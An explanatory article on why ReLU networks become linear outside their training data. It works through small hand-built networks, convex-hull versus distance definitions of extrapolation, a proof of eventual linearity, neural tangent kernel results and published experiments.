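# Do ReLU neural networks extrapolate linearly, and does a bias towards simple functions explain it?

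## What is a ReLU network, and what counts as outside its training data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function roughly reproduces a set of examples. A ReLU network builds its function from a simple nonlinear one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's function always consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. With enough pieces, it can follow almost any curve closely over the range of the examples. Beyond that range it tends to continue in a straight line. One natural explanation is that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and a straight line is about the simplest continuation.

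In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network to reproduce y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The network fits the parabola almost exactly in that range, but past x = 3 it continues along a straight line. If that line keeps the parabola's slope at x = 3, which is 6, its equation is y = 6x − 9. At x = 30 the line would then give 171, while the correct value is 900.

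### A network small enough to write down

Take a network with one number x going in, one number coming out, and a single row of units in between:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ) + c

Each term of the sum is one *unit*. Unit i multiplies the input by a *weight* wᵢ, adds a *bias* bᵢ, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight aᵢ. The constant c is another bias, added to the sum. A *layer* is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next.

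Unit i outputs zero where wᵢx + bᵢ is negative, and its output is a sloping straight line where wᵢx + bᵢ is positive. The point where it switches, x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, is the unit's *kink*. From left to right across the kink, the slope of f changes by aᵢ|wᵢ| whatever the sign of wᵢ, because a positive wᵢ adds a slope of aᵢwᵢ and a negative wᵢ removes it. Between kinks, f is a straight line.

Six units are enough to do a passable x² by hand:

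f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, −x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2) + 2 max(0, −x − 2)

The kinks sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 (two units share the one at 0). The function equals x² exactly at every whole number from −3 to 3, and is too high by 0.25 halfway between them. To the right of x = 2, all three right-hand units are on, so f is the line 5x − 6 and f(30) = 144. Adding units reduces the error inside the interval, since a straight piece of width h that joins two points of the parabola misses it by at most h²/4, but it helps little at x = 30. The last piece before x = 3 has slope 6 − h, so as the pieces shrink, the prediction rises from 144 towards a limit of 171.

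Nobody sets the weights by hand in practice. Training starts from random values and lowers a *training loss*, a number that measures how badly the network fits its examples. For examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) a common choice is the average squared error, (1/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)². *Gradient descent* works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight and bias, moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. For an output weight aᵢ the response is

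(2/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) max(0, wᵢxⱼ + bᵢ),

so an example pushes on a unit only if the unit is on at that example. The same goes for wᵢ and bᵢ.

In effect, the training examples move the kinks. Rocha and colleagues fitted twelve-unit networks to x² on [−3, 3], using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced examples. The networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 kinks respectively, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Each unit can add at most one kink, so the count could not exceed twelve. Since it rose only from 10 to 12, nearly all of the improvement came from putting the kinks in better places.

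A ReLU network with more inputs and layers is still piecewise linear. A first-layer unit with many inputs has its kink along a flat sheet, the set of points where its weighted sum is zero. A unit in a later layer takes in functions that already have kinks, so it can switch on and off several times along one line. In general, the units divide the input space into convex, flat-sided *linear regions*, and on region k the network computes an *affine* function, a linear map plus a constant, Aₖx + bₖ (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*).

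### What the examples leave open

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. Adding a seventh unit, a · max(0, x − 4), to the six-unit network above therefore leaves the loss unchanged for every value of a, because the unit outputs zero for all x ≤ 4, which covers the training range [−3, 3]. At x = 30 the unit adds 26a. The network outputs 144 with a = 0 and the correct 900 with a ≈ 29.1, and other values of a can produce any other output. Plain gradient descent would not correct a either, because the unit is off at every training example, so its weights get zero gradient and stay at their random starting values.

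This has little to do with ReLUs in particular. Ord (2024) points out in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and that people narrow them down by requiring smoothness, preferring simplicity, or using a *prior*, a judgement made before seeing the data about which functions are likely. This is true both between the examples and beyond them, but functions that fit the examples can differ much more far from them. Suppose the slope always stays between −6 and 6. Two functions that agree at examples 0.1 apart can then differ by at most 0.6 between those examples. Beyond the last example, (3, 9), the same limit allows any value from −153 to 171 at x = 30, and the range keeps widening with distance.

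*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes neural networks' trouble with extrapolation to their flexibility, since they make almost no assumptions about the process that generated the data. That seems right at moderate distances from the data, but it is a little misleading far away, because building a function from a finite number of flat pieces is a strong assumption. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu and colleagues ask which of the many fitting functions gradient descent picks, because a network can behave arbitrarily outside its data unless something in training constrains it.

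### Inside, outside and far away

*Interpolation* means, loosely, predicting between known examples, and *extrapolation* predicting beyond them. With one input the line between them is easy to draw. With many inputs the usual tool is the *convex hull*. A convex combination of the training inputs is a weighted average of them, Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with weights αᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. The convex hull is the set of all such averages. For one input it is the interval from the smallest example to the largest; for two it is the polygon a rubber band would make around the points. A new input inside the hull then counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation. (Ord would split the second group further. If all the examples happen to lie on one line through a plane, a point off that line is a different sort of problem from a point further along it, since the examples contain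 no variation at all in the new direction.)

Xu and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere. They take the region D that the training distribution covers, choose a distribution P over inputs outside D, and define the *extrapolation error* as the average loss there,

E over x drawn from P of ℓ(f(x), g(x)),

where f is the trained network, g the true function and ℓ a loss such as the squared difference. If the training inputs came from [−3, −1] and [1, 3], then x = 0 would be inside the hull and yet outside D. For most purposes in one dimension this hardly matters. The choice of P matters a great deal. Take the line 6x − 9 as the network's continuation of x². It falls short of the parabola by (x − 3)², so with squared loss and P uniform on [3, 6] the extrapolation error is 16.2. With P uniform on [3, 30] it is about 106,000. The network is the same in both cases, and a statement that it "extrapolates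 badly" means little without a distance attached.

Xu and colleagues credit two 1992 papers, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, with showing that MLPs fail to extrapolate even simple polynomials. But in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels were writing about classifiers for fault diagnosis, and they blamed a mismatch between application and technique rather than the MLP.

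Under the hull definition, almost every new input is outside the training data when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. A ball whose radius shrinks by 5 per cent keeps 86 per cent of its volume in three dimensions but only 0.6 per cent in a hundred. New points therefore tend to land near the edge, outside the hull of the training points.

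Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this into a general claim. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi, which shows that if fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull goes to zero as d grows. At d = 100 that threshold is about eleven trillion points. Real images are not evenly spread through a ball, so they also tested three standard image collections. They passed the images through a network already trained on photographs, which turns each image into 512 numbers, and checked hull membership on a random selection of those numbers. With 10 of the 512, between 90 and 95 per cent of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14 per cent for handwritten digits (MNIST), 1 per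 cent for the large photo collection ImageNet and zero for the small photos of CIFAR. Since such networks classify test images very well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will be right.

Even if images vary in only a few underlying ways, new images can still fall outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a single bent curve, which has just one underlying coordinate, and found that the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the flat space the curve winds through. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued by contrast that a new point lying between two old ones along such a curve is interpolation, even if it is off the straight line joining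 them. He trained a second network to compress the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and found that 4 or 8 numbers kept nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images were inside the hull.

Both results can hold because they concern different coordinates, and neither set is obviously the correct one. Freeborn attributes some of the confusion over whether networks interpolate or extrapolate to a lack of shared, clearly understood terms. Balestriero and colleagues also showed that compressing data can hide whether a point lies outside the convex hull of the others. Every corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the convex hull of the other corners, but popular methods for drawing data in two dimensions do not preserve this fact.

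The more useful part of the reply concerns distance. When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 compressed numbers instead of 8, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, so he could ask what predicted a correct classification. It was mostly the distance to the nearest training example. Hull membership added little that held up from one network and dataset to the next. (An MLP that was poor at CIFAR broke the pattern on some measures of distance.)

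In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units of pixel distance from the hull, or roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Two training images picked at random are on average 4,838 apart. By comparison, the input x = 30 lies 27 beyond the edge of an interval 6 wide, or four and a half widths away.

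"Outside the hull" and "far away" are therefore separate properties. The edge of the hull appears nowhere in a ReLU network's formula, so there is no particular reason for the network's behaviour to change there. The formula does contain kinks. The *tail* is the part of the function beyond the data in some chosen direction, and the *tail slope* is the constant rate of change it settles to. The tail of any finite network must eventually become a straight line, because the network has finitely many kinks. It remains to ask how soon after the last example this happens, and what determines the slope, since the examples do not.

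## Why must every ReLU network become linear far enough away?

In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, no unit switches on or off past the outermost kink. In other ReLU networks, a point moving straight outwards also eventually stops crossing kinks. This is less obvious because with two or more inputs, a unit's kink is a line or surface, possibly bent, that may extend to infinity.

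### A three-unit example

Let units A and B take the input x, and let unit C take the outputs of A and B:

A = max(0, x), B = max(0, x − 2), f(x) = C = max(0, 1 − A + 2B)

| Input | A | B | C | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | on | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | on | 1 − x |
| 1 to 2 | on | off | off | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | on | on | off | 0 |
| x above 3 | on | on | on | x − 3 |

The output has kinks at 0, 1 and 3. Unit C causes the last two, because it switches off at 1 and on again at 3. Unit B switches at 2, but C is off there, so the output has no kink. The slope is 0 in the left tail and 1 in the right tail. Three units allow eight on/off patterns, but only five occur.

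### The proof

Start by fixing the on/off state of every unit. The ReLUs then disappear, because a unit that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged and a unit that is off multiplies it by zero. What remains is a chain of affine maps, and a chain of affine maps is affine. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the result out explicitly. With two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) it is f(x) = Vx + a, where

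V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁ and a = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁b₁ + W₃Σ₂b₂ + b₃.

The W's and b's are the layers' weights and biases, and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive unit. For the last row of the table, this gives V = 1 and a = −3.

The inputs that produce one particular pattern form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. For a first-layer unit, the inputs with a positive weighted sum are those on one side of a flat sheet, a region called a half-space. Among inputs that share a first-layer pattern, the weighted sums in the second layer are affine in x, so each second-layer condition also selects a half-space, and the same holds layer after layer. A network with N units therefore has at most 2^N such sets. Each is an intersection of N half-spaces, so it is convex, because an intersection of convex sets is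 convex.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these sets *activation regions* and point out that much of the literature confuses them with linear regions. A linear region can be a union of several activation regions, so it need not be convex. For example, a ReLU network can compute max(0, min(x, y)), because min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y). This function is zero wherever either input is negative, including at (3, −1) and (−1, 3), but it equals 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1). A straight path can therefore leave a linear region and return to it, so the last step of the proof would fail if it used linear regions instead of activation regions.

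That step follows a ray: the points p + tv, where p is a starting point, v a direction, and t runs from 0 upwards. A ray meets a convex set in a single interval, if at all. Finitely many intervals cover the whole ray, and finitely many intervals of finite length could not, so one of them is infinitely long and contains every t beyond some distance T. From there on the network applies a single affine map, and

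f(p + tv) = t · Vv + (Vp + a),

which is a straight line in t with slope Vv. Hein and colleagues prove the same thing by contradiction. If the ray changed regions infinitely often, it would have to return to a region it had left, and by convexity it could never have left. (They needed the lemma to show that classifiers become ever more confident far from their data.)

The argument holds for any weights, whether random, trained or set by hand. Besides plain MLPs, Hein and colleagues include networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and max pooling, and Hanin and Rolnick prove the convexity step for any continuous piecewise linear unit. The argument does not cover networks that multiply two computed values together, since the product of two affine functions is quadratic.

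The proof does not quite cover smooth relatives of the ReLU, but *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves a version that does. Along any direction, the gap between the network and some straight line shrinks to zero. For a ReLU network the gap is exactly zero beyond T, while for a smooth unit such as Swish it may only approach zero. Networks built from tanh units, which level off on both sides, approach a constant instead.

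### Each direction has its own slope

Far from the origin, a ReLU network can follow different linear functions in different directions. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right. With d inputs, a network with 2d ReLU units can compute the L1 norm |x₁| + … + |x_d|. At distance t from the origin in the direction of a unit vector v, this norm equals t times the L1 norm of v. In two dimensions, it therefore rises by 1 per unit of distance along an axis and by about 1.41 along a diagonal.

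Euclidean distance from the origin is also linear along every ray that starts there, but no finite ReLU network computes it exactly, because its contours are circles and a ReLU network's contours consist of straight pieces. A network can approximate it by taking the largest of 16 projections onto evenly spaced directions in the plane, which is at most 2 per cent too low. This percentage is the same at every distance, so the error is up to 0.02 at distance 1 and about 19 at distance 1,000.

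Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, take apart a network with two inputs and two units:

f(x, y) = max(0, x + y + 1) − 2 max(0, x + y) − 1

It divides the plane into three parallel bands. The output is −1 where x + y is below −1, x + y where that sum is between −1 and 0, and −(x + y) where it is above 0. (The paper omits the final −1 from the last two pieces, which would leave a jump between the bands.) Far enough out, each step of (1, 0) lowers the output by 1, each step of (1, 1) lowers it by 2, and steps of (−1, 0) don't change it. Steps of (1, −1) never change x + y, so a point moving that way stays in its band and its output stays constant, at −0.5 if it starts at (−0.5, 0) and at 0 if it starts at the origin.

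So the starting point affects the height of the tail but not its slope. Two parallel rays stay a fixed distance apart, and a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces has a maximum steepness, so the outputs along the two rays differ by at most a fixed amount. If the tails had different slopes, that difference would grow without limit.

### Networks without biases

For any t > 0, max(0, tz) = t · max(0, z). If a network has no biases, this factor t passes through every layer untouched, and

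f(tx) = t · f(x)

holds exactly, at every distance. Such a network is straight along each ray from the origin from the very start, and its activation regions are cones with their tips at the origin. With one input it can only be two half-lines that meet at (0, 0). The best squared-error fit it could make to x² on [−3, 3] is 2.25|x|, which gives 6.75 at x = 3 instead of 9. A network needs biases to bend anywhere else.

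Far from the origin, though, biases stop affecting the slope. Multiplying the input by t gives the same result as dividing every bias by t and multiplying the output by t, an identity that Hanin and Rolnick use to count regions. As t grows, the divided biases shrink to zero, so the tail slope along a direction v is the network's output at v with all its biases deleted. In the three-unit example, deleting them turns C into max(0, −A + 2B) with A = B = max(0, x), which is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, matching the table.

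For one input and one row of units, the right tail slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with positive wᵢ, and the left tail slope is the same sum over those with negative wᵢ. Rocha and colleagues checked this on a network of 64 GELU units, a smooth ReLU variant common in language models, after training it on x² over [−3, 3]. The sum was 5.50 over the 34 units with positive wᵢ and −5.93 over the 30 with negative wᵢ, matching the slopes measured at x = 200 and x = −200.

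### Why universal approximation is no objection

This is consistent with the well-known theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, because the theorem applies only on a bounded set of inputs. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) quotes it as the result that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one. The set and the permitted error are chosen first, and the size of the network depends on both. For example, staying within 0.01 of x² by joining points on the parabola takes 30 straight pieces on [−3, 3] and 300 on [−30, 30]. The larger network becomes linear just beyond 30 instead of just beyond 3. No finite ReLU network stays within any fixed distance of x² on the whole line.

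Arora and colleagues also prove an approximation theorem for all of space, but it covers only functions whose absolute value, raised to some power, has a finite integral. Such a function has almost all its mass inside some bounded set, so a network can follow it there and output zero everywhere else. The theorem does not cover x² or sin x. Any straight tail differs from sin x by at least 1 somewhere, so its largest error is no smaller than that of predicting zero everywhere.

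Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise affine function with finitely many pieces, and every such function is the output of some ReLU network. Because there are finitely many pieces, the function must become linear far enough out along any ray, but the pieces can otherwise be arranged in any way that keeps the function continuous.

### A network that zigzags just outside its data

That freedom extends to the area right next to the data. The six-unit network for x² in the previous section has its last kink at 2 and follows the line 5x − 6 from there on. Add eleven units with kinks at 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 13:

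10 max(0, x − 3) − 20 max(0, x − 4) + 20 max(0, x − 5) − … − 20 max(0, x − 12) + 10 max(0, x − 13)

All eleven units are off throughout [−3, 3], like the seventh unit in the previous section, and don't change the training loss. Between 3 and 13, the network's slope alternates between 15 and −5. It outputs 24 at x = 4, 19 at 5, 34 at 6 and 29 at 7. After 13, it returns to the line 5x − 6. Changing the last coefficient from 10 to another number could give the right tail any slope.

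A six-unit network padded with eleven units that do nothing has the same architecture as the zigzagging one, and the same loss. Architecture alone therefore does not determine what happens near the data. It also puts no limit on T, because multiplying every bias in a network by 1,000 moves all its kinks 1,000 times further out. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* likewise points out that the argument from finitely many regions in earlier work guarantees only *eventual* linearity, then proves a rate of convergence for one idealised kind of training.

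Depth makes much worse zigzags possible. The function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, forming one tooth. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two teeth, and chaining ten copies gives 512, made of 1,024 straight pieces, from only 20 units. If this zigzag were shifted to start at x = 3, it would not affect the training loss.

Such networks seem to be rare, however. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under mild conditions on random weights and biases, the average number of activation regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units, with no extra factor for depth. In their 2019 experiments, they found much the same during training. A network with three layers of 32 units, trained on handwritten digits, had roughly 96 regions along a line, about one per unit. Training on random labels, which the network could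 only memorise, raised the count slightly.

### Where the kinks lie before training

For a network with one input and one row of units it is possible to say exactly where the kinks start out. Suppose each weight w and each bias b is an independent draw from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The kink is at −b/w, and it lies further than t from the origin when |b| is more than t times |w|. Plot (w, b) as a point in the plane. All angles are equally likely, and the condition holds in four wedges around the b-axis, each with angle arctan(1/t). Dividing by the full circle gives the share of kinks beyond distance t:

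4 arctan(1/t) / 2π = (2/π) arctan(1/t)

Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, derives the complementary share, (2/π) arctan R, inside (−R, R). If the weights and biases are instead uniform on the same interval centred on zero, Holmes finds that the share beyond R is 1/(2R) for any R of at least 1.

| Distance from 0 | Kinks beyond it, normal draws | Kinks beyond it, uniform draws | Expected bending beyond it, normal draws |
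|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 6% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 2% | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The last column concerns the total variation of the slope, the sum of the absolute changes in slope at all the kinks. A unit's kink is far out when its w is small compared with its b, and the slope changes there by only |a||w|, where a is the unit's output weight. If a is drawn independently of w and b, the expected share of the total variation beyond t is 1 − t/√(1 + t²), which falls roughly as 1/(2t²).

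So a network can look linear on a plot well before the distance T in the theorem. With 1,000 units whose weights and biases are drawn from the same normal distribution, the outermost kink has a median distance of about 920 from the origin, and the network is exactly linear only beyond that kink. But 99.5 per cent of the expected bending lies within a distance of 10.

These figures depend on the relative scale of weights and biases. If the spread of the biases is s times that of the weights, the share of kinks beyond distance t is (2/π) arctan(s/t). Hanin and Rolnick initialized biases with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their recipe for weights, applied to a single input, gives a standard deviation of about 1.4, so roughly one kink in 2,200 lies beyond distance 1. Holmes also describes an opposite case, in which he draws all the weights jointly from a ball. Individual weights then shrink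 as the network gets wider, and only about 25 of 1,000 kinks are expected between −1 and 1.

Many networks start with biases of zero. Every kink of a one-input, one-row network is then at the origin, and the network is a pair of half-lines until the first training step. Holmes's calculations cover only untrained networks, though he expects similar results for networks with many more units than the data require. Hanin and Rolnick note that biases grow during training and that the bounded regions spread outwards as they do. If the biases start at zero and there are data on both sides of the origin, any kink beyond the last example got there during training. A fifth of the kinks are already more than 3 from the origin before training if the weights and biases start with equal spreads.

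## How soon after leaving the data does linearity set in?

A finite ReLU network is exactly linear beyond its outermost kink, but the architecture allows that kink to lie anywhere, so how soon linearity sets in depends on training. Training is hard to analyse because the kinks move while the network learns. The best-understood case is a network so wide that each weight changes only slightly during training and the kinks hardly move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler's 2018 theory gives a formula for the trained network in this case.

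### Why a very wide network acts like regression with a fixed kernel

Take a network with one row of m units. Write x̂ = (x, 1) for the input with a 1 appended, so that a unit's bias is just one more weight, and let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ · x̂).

All the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size, since a sum of m random terms with mean zero grows like √m.

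In a network with m units, the output responds to any single weight at a rate of order 1/√m. If all m units shift their weights by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1, which is enough to fit ordinary data. With a million units, each weight moves by about a thousandth, so the kinks barely move from their random initial positions.

Now consider one step of gradient descent on the loss ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)². Let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which the output at x responds to each weight. A step of size η changes the weights by −η Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ), and this changes the output at any other input x by

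−η Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) K(x, xⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K(x, x′) measures how much correcting the network's output at x′ changes its output at x. It changes during training in a narrow network but barely changes in a very wide one. At infinite width it keeps its starting value, which is no longer random because it averages over infinitely many units. This limit is called the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). It applies in the *kernel regime*, where the network has infinite width, its random starting weights are on the right scale, and the training steps are infinitesimally small.

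Every training step therefore adds some multiple of the same n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), one per example. If training continues until the network fits all n examples, those n conditions determine the n multiples. Collect the training inputs in X and the targets in Y, and let f₀ be the untrained network. Then

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

Averaged over random initializations, f₀ is zero, which leaves K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, the ordinary kernel regression prediction. Xu and colleagues' *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* also describes this prediction, equivalently, as the function that fits the examples with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the features from the randomly placed units.

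The original proof of the formula assumed test inputs of length at most 1, which would rule out extrapolation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, remove this assumption by observing that for any given input, at any distance, a wide enough network satisfies the proof's bound. The required width grows with the distance, so for a real network, whose width is fixed, the formula becomes less reliable further out.

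### Solving a small case

For one row of ReLU units the kernel has a closed form. Each unit supplies two kinds of feature: max(0, w · x̂), from its output weight, and x̂ itself wherever the unit is on, from its input weights. Averaging over normally distributed w gives, for a single input and up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = [2(π − θ)(1 + xx′) + |x − x′|] / 2π, with θ = |arctan x − arctan x′|.

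Solving three equations gives the average network trained on three examples of y = x², at x = −3, 0 and 3. Its slope is 3.048 just past x = 3 and settles at 3.041 far away, so the network is practically straight from the last example onwards. Its slope there is only about half the parabola's slope of 6 at x = 3.

Differentiating K twice shows that, beyond the last example, an example at x′ contributes curvature proportional to (x − x′)/(1 + x²)². When the examples are symmetric about the origin, as these are, the slope at x therefore differs from its limit by C/(1 + x²), where C depends on the examples and is only 0.066 here.

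It is not always so small. If we measure x in units six times larger and y in units thirty-six times larger, the examples become (−0.5, 0.25), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.25), which still lie on y = x².

| Position | Slope as a share of the tail slope, examples at −3, 0, 3 | Same examples, rescaled to −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just past the last example | 100.2% | 80% |
| Twice as far from the origin | 100.1% | 87% |
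| Ten times as far | 100.0% | 99% |

In the rescaled version, the slope rises by a quarter after the last example because many of the kinks lie beyond the data. When weights and biases are drawn from a normal distribution, 20 per cent of the kinks lie more than 3 from the origin, but 70 per cent lie more than 0.5 from it. A wide network whose inputs are small compared with its biases therefore does most of its bending outside the data.

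### The theorem of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues proved a general version for any number of inputs. Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network (one row of units, then the output) in the kernel regime, with squared loss. Fix a direction v and let x₀ = tv. As t → ∞,

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β_v · h for every h > 0,

where β_v is a constant, the tail slope in direction v. Moreover, for any ε > 0, once t is of order 1/ε,

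|(f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀))/h − β_v| < ε.

Reducing the error in the slope tenfold requires going at most about ten times as far out. The argument from finitely many regions does not apply to an infinitely wide network, because there is always another kink further out. Such a network generally approaches a line without ever becoming exactly straight.

The proof begins by writing the trained network in terms of the features above. A unit with weights w contributes β¹_w · x̂ + β²_w (w · x̂) where it is on and zero where it is off, and f(x) is an average of these contributions over w. Because the coefficients β¹_w and β²_w depend on the training examples but not on x, the slope between tv and (t + h)v has a steady part from the units that are on at tv and a correction from the units that switch on or off in between.

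For the steady part, a unit is on at tv if w · (tv, 1) ≥ 0. Dividing by t does not change the sign, so the condition is the same as

w · (v, 1/t) ≥ 0.

As in finite networks, the bias matters less further out, and the condition approaches w · (v, 0) ≥ 0. The weight vectors for which the condition at distance t and its limit disagree lie in two thin wedges between planes that meet at an angle of arctan(1/t). The wedges therefore contain a share arctan(1/t)/π of all units, which is 3.2 per cent at t = 10 and 0.32 per cent at t = 100. These are the units whose kinks still lie ahead on the ray. With one input, the share of kinks beyond distance t, counting both sides of the origin, was (2/π) arctan(1/t). The wedges contain the half on the side towards which the input is moving.

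For the correction, the share of units that switch between t and t + h is at most about h/(πt(t + h)). Their effect on the output scales with the input size, roughly t + h, and computing a slope divides it by h, which leaves a term of order 1/t. Both parts therefore approach their limits at least as fast as 1/t, which is the theorem.

The true rate is better than this. K grows in proportion to x̂, so K for the input (tv, 1) is t times K for (v, 1/t). The average trained network therefore has the form f(tv) = t · G(1/t) for some function G, and G is smooth once tv is past the data. Expanding G in powers of 1/t gives

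f(tv) = G₀t + G₁ + G₂/t + …

The slope at t is G₀ − G₂/t² + …, with no 1/t term because the two contributions of that order in the proof cancel. Its error therefore shrinks like 1/t², and t of order 1/√ε is enough to reduce the error to ε. The small example follows the same law, with an error of C/(1 + x²). In untrained networks, the share of the bending beyond t also falls like 1/t².

### What the theorem leaves out

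The theorem covers only rays from the origin, but the same expansion works, with different constants, for a ray from another point p, because (p + tv, 1) = t(v + p/t, 1/t). The restriction on depth matters more. Xu and colleagues expect their technique to extend to deeper networks but do not prove this. Ziomek and colleagues prove that the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth grows in proportion to the length of the input, apart from a remainder that grows more slowly, but they give no rate.

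The constant in "of order 1/ε" depends on the training data, as the rescaled parabola shows, and the theorem gives no numerical value for it. This makes it hard to estimate how far from the data a particular network becomes nearly linear.

The restriction to the kernel regime is the most serious limitation. A twelve-unit network fitted to x² improves mainly by moving its kinks to better places, which an infinitely wide network in this regime cannot do. Rocha and colleagues make a related distinction between the kernel argument, which describes what gradient descent converges to, and the picture of flat pieces, which describes what the architecture can represent. For finite networks whose kinks move, the evidence on how soon the tails straighten is experimental.

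### Measuring straightness in trained networks

Xu and colleagues ran a large set of such experiments in 2020. They trained ordinary finite networks on four families of target:

- quadratic functions xᵀAx, with the entries of A drawn at random between −1 and 1;
- sums of cosines, Σ cos(2πxᵢ);
- sums of square roots, Σ √xᵢ, for non-negative inputs only;
- the L1 norm.

The inputs had 1, 2 or 8 dimensions. Each training set had 20,000 points, drawn either from a cube extending 0.5 or 1 from the origin along each axis or from the surface of a sphere of radius 0.5 or 1. The networks had one or three hidden layers, with 64, 128 or 512 units in each. The learning rate started at 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 and was halved every 50 passes through the data. Each batch had 32, 64 or 128 examples. Training lasted 250 passes and used either plain stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which adapts the step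 size for each weight. Some networks started from the random weights used in the kernel theory and others from PyTorch's default initialization.

They tested for straightness on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, using 5,000 random directions from the origin for each. Along each direction, they recorded the network's output from the edge of the training region out to a distance of 10r, in steps of r/10, where r is the size of the region. They then fitted a straight line to the outputs and computed R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means the outputs lie exactly on the line.

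Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that more than 96 per cent of the R² values were above 0.99, although they write in the main text that the values were "always" above it. They conclude that along most directions the function becomes linear immediately outside the training data.

The measurements don't quite support "immediately", because R² over such a long range can be high even for a function that bends. The curve y = x², measured from x = 1 to x = 11, has an R² of about 0.96. A function with slope 2.9 over the first tenth of the range and slope 1 over the rest gets just above 0.99. A network could therefore bend a good deal within one data radius of the edge and still pass. The experiment does establish that nearly all of these networks were close to straight over most of the range from r to 10r beyond the data, across different depths, widths, optimisers and starting weights,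 which is still a strong result for networks this far from infinite width.

Newer, smaller tests agree with the earlier finding. Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, with five random starts each. Outside the data, the networks typically continued the trend at the edge in a straight line. These plain networks were the baseline for a comparison with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each input. Mean predictions on three curves can show a kink at the edge, but three curves are too few to establish what happens across many settings.

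Rocha and colleagues compared the ReLU network for x², which continues in a straight line past x = 3, with networks of 64 sigmoid or GELU units trained on the same target, over the interval [−6, 6]. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs in both directions, but they saturate one at a time as the input moves out. The sigmoid network therefore kept rising past the edge of the data, where its target was 9, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network followed the parabola most closely of the three on this interval, though it too is linear far away. So a smooth network can take some distance to show its eventual behaviour, even when that behaviour is known.

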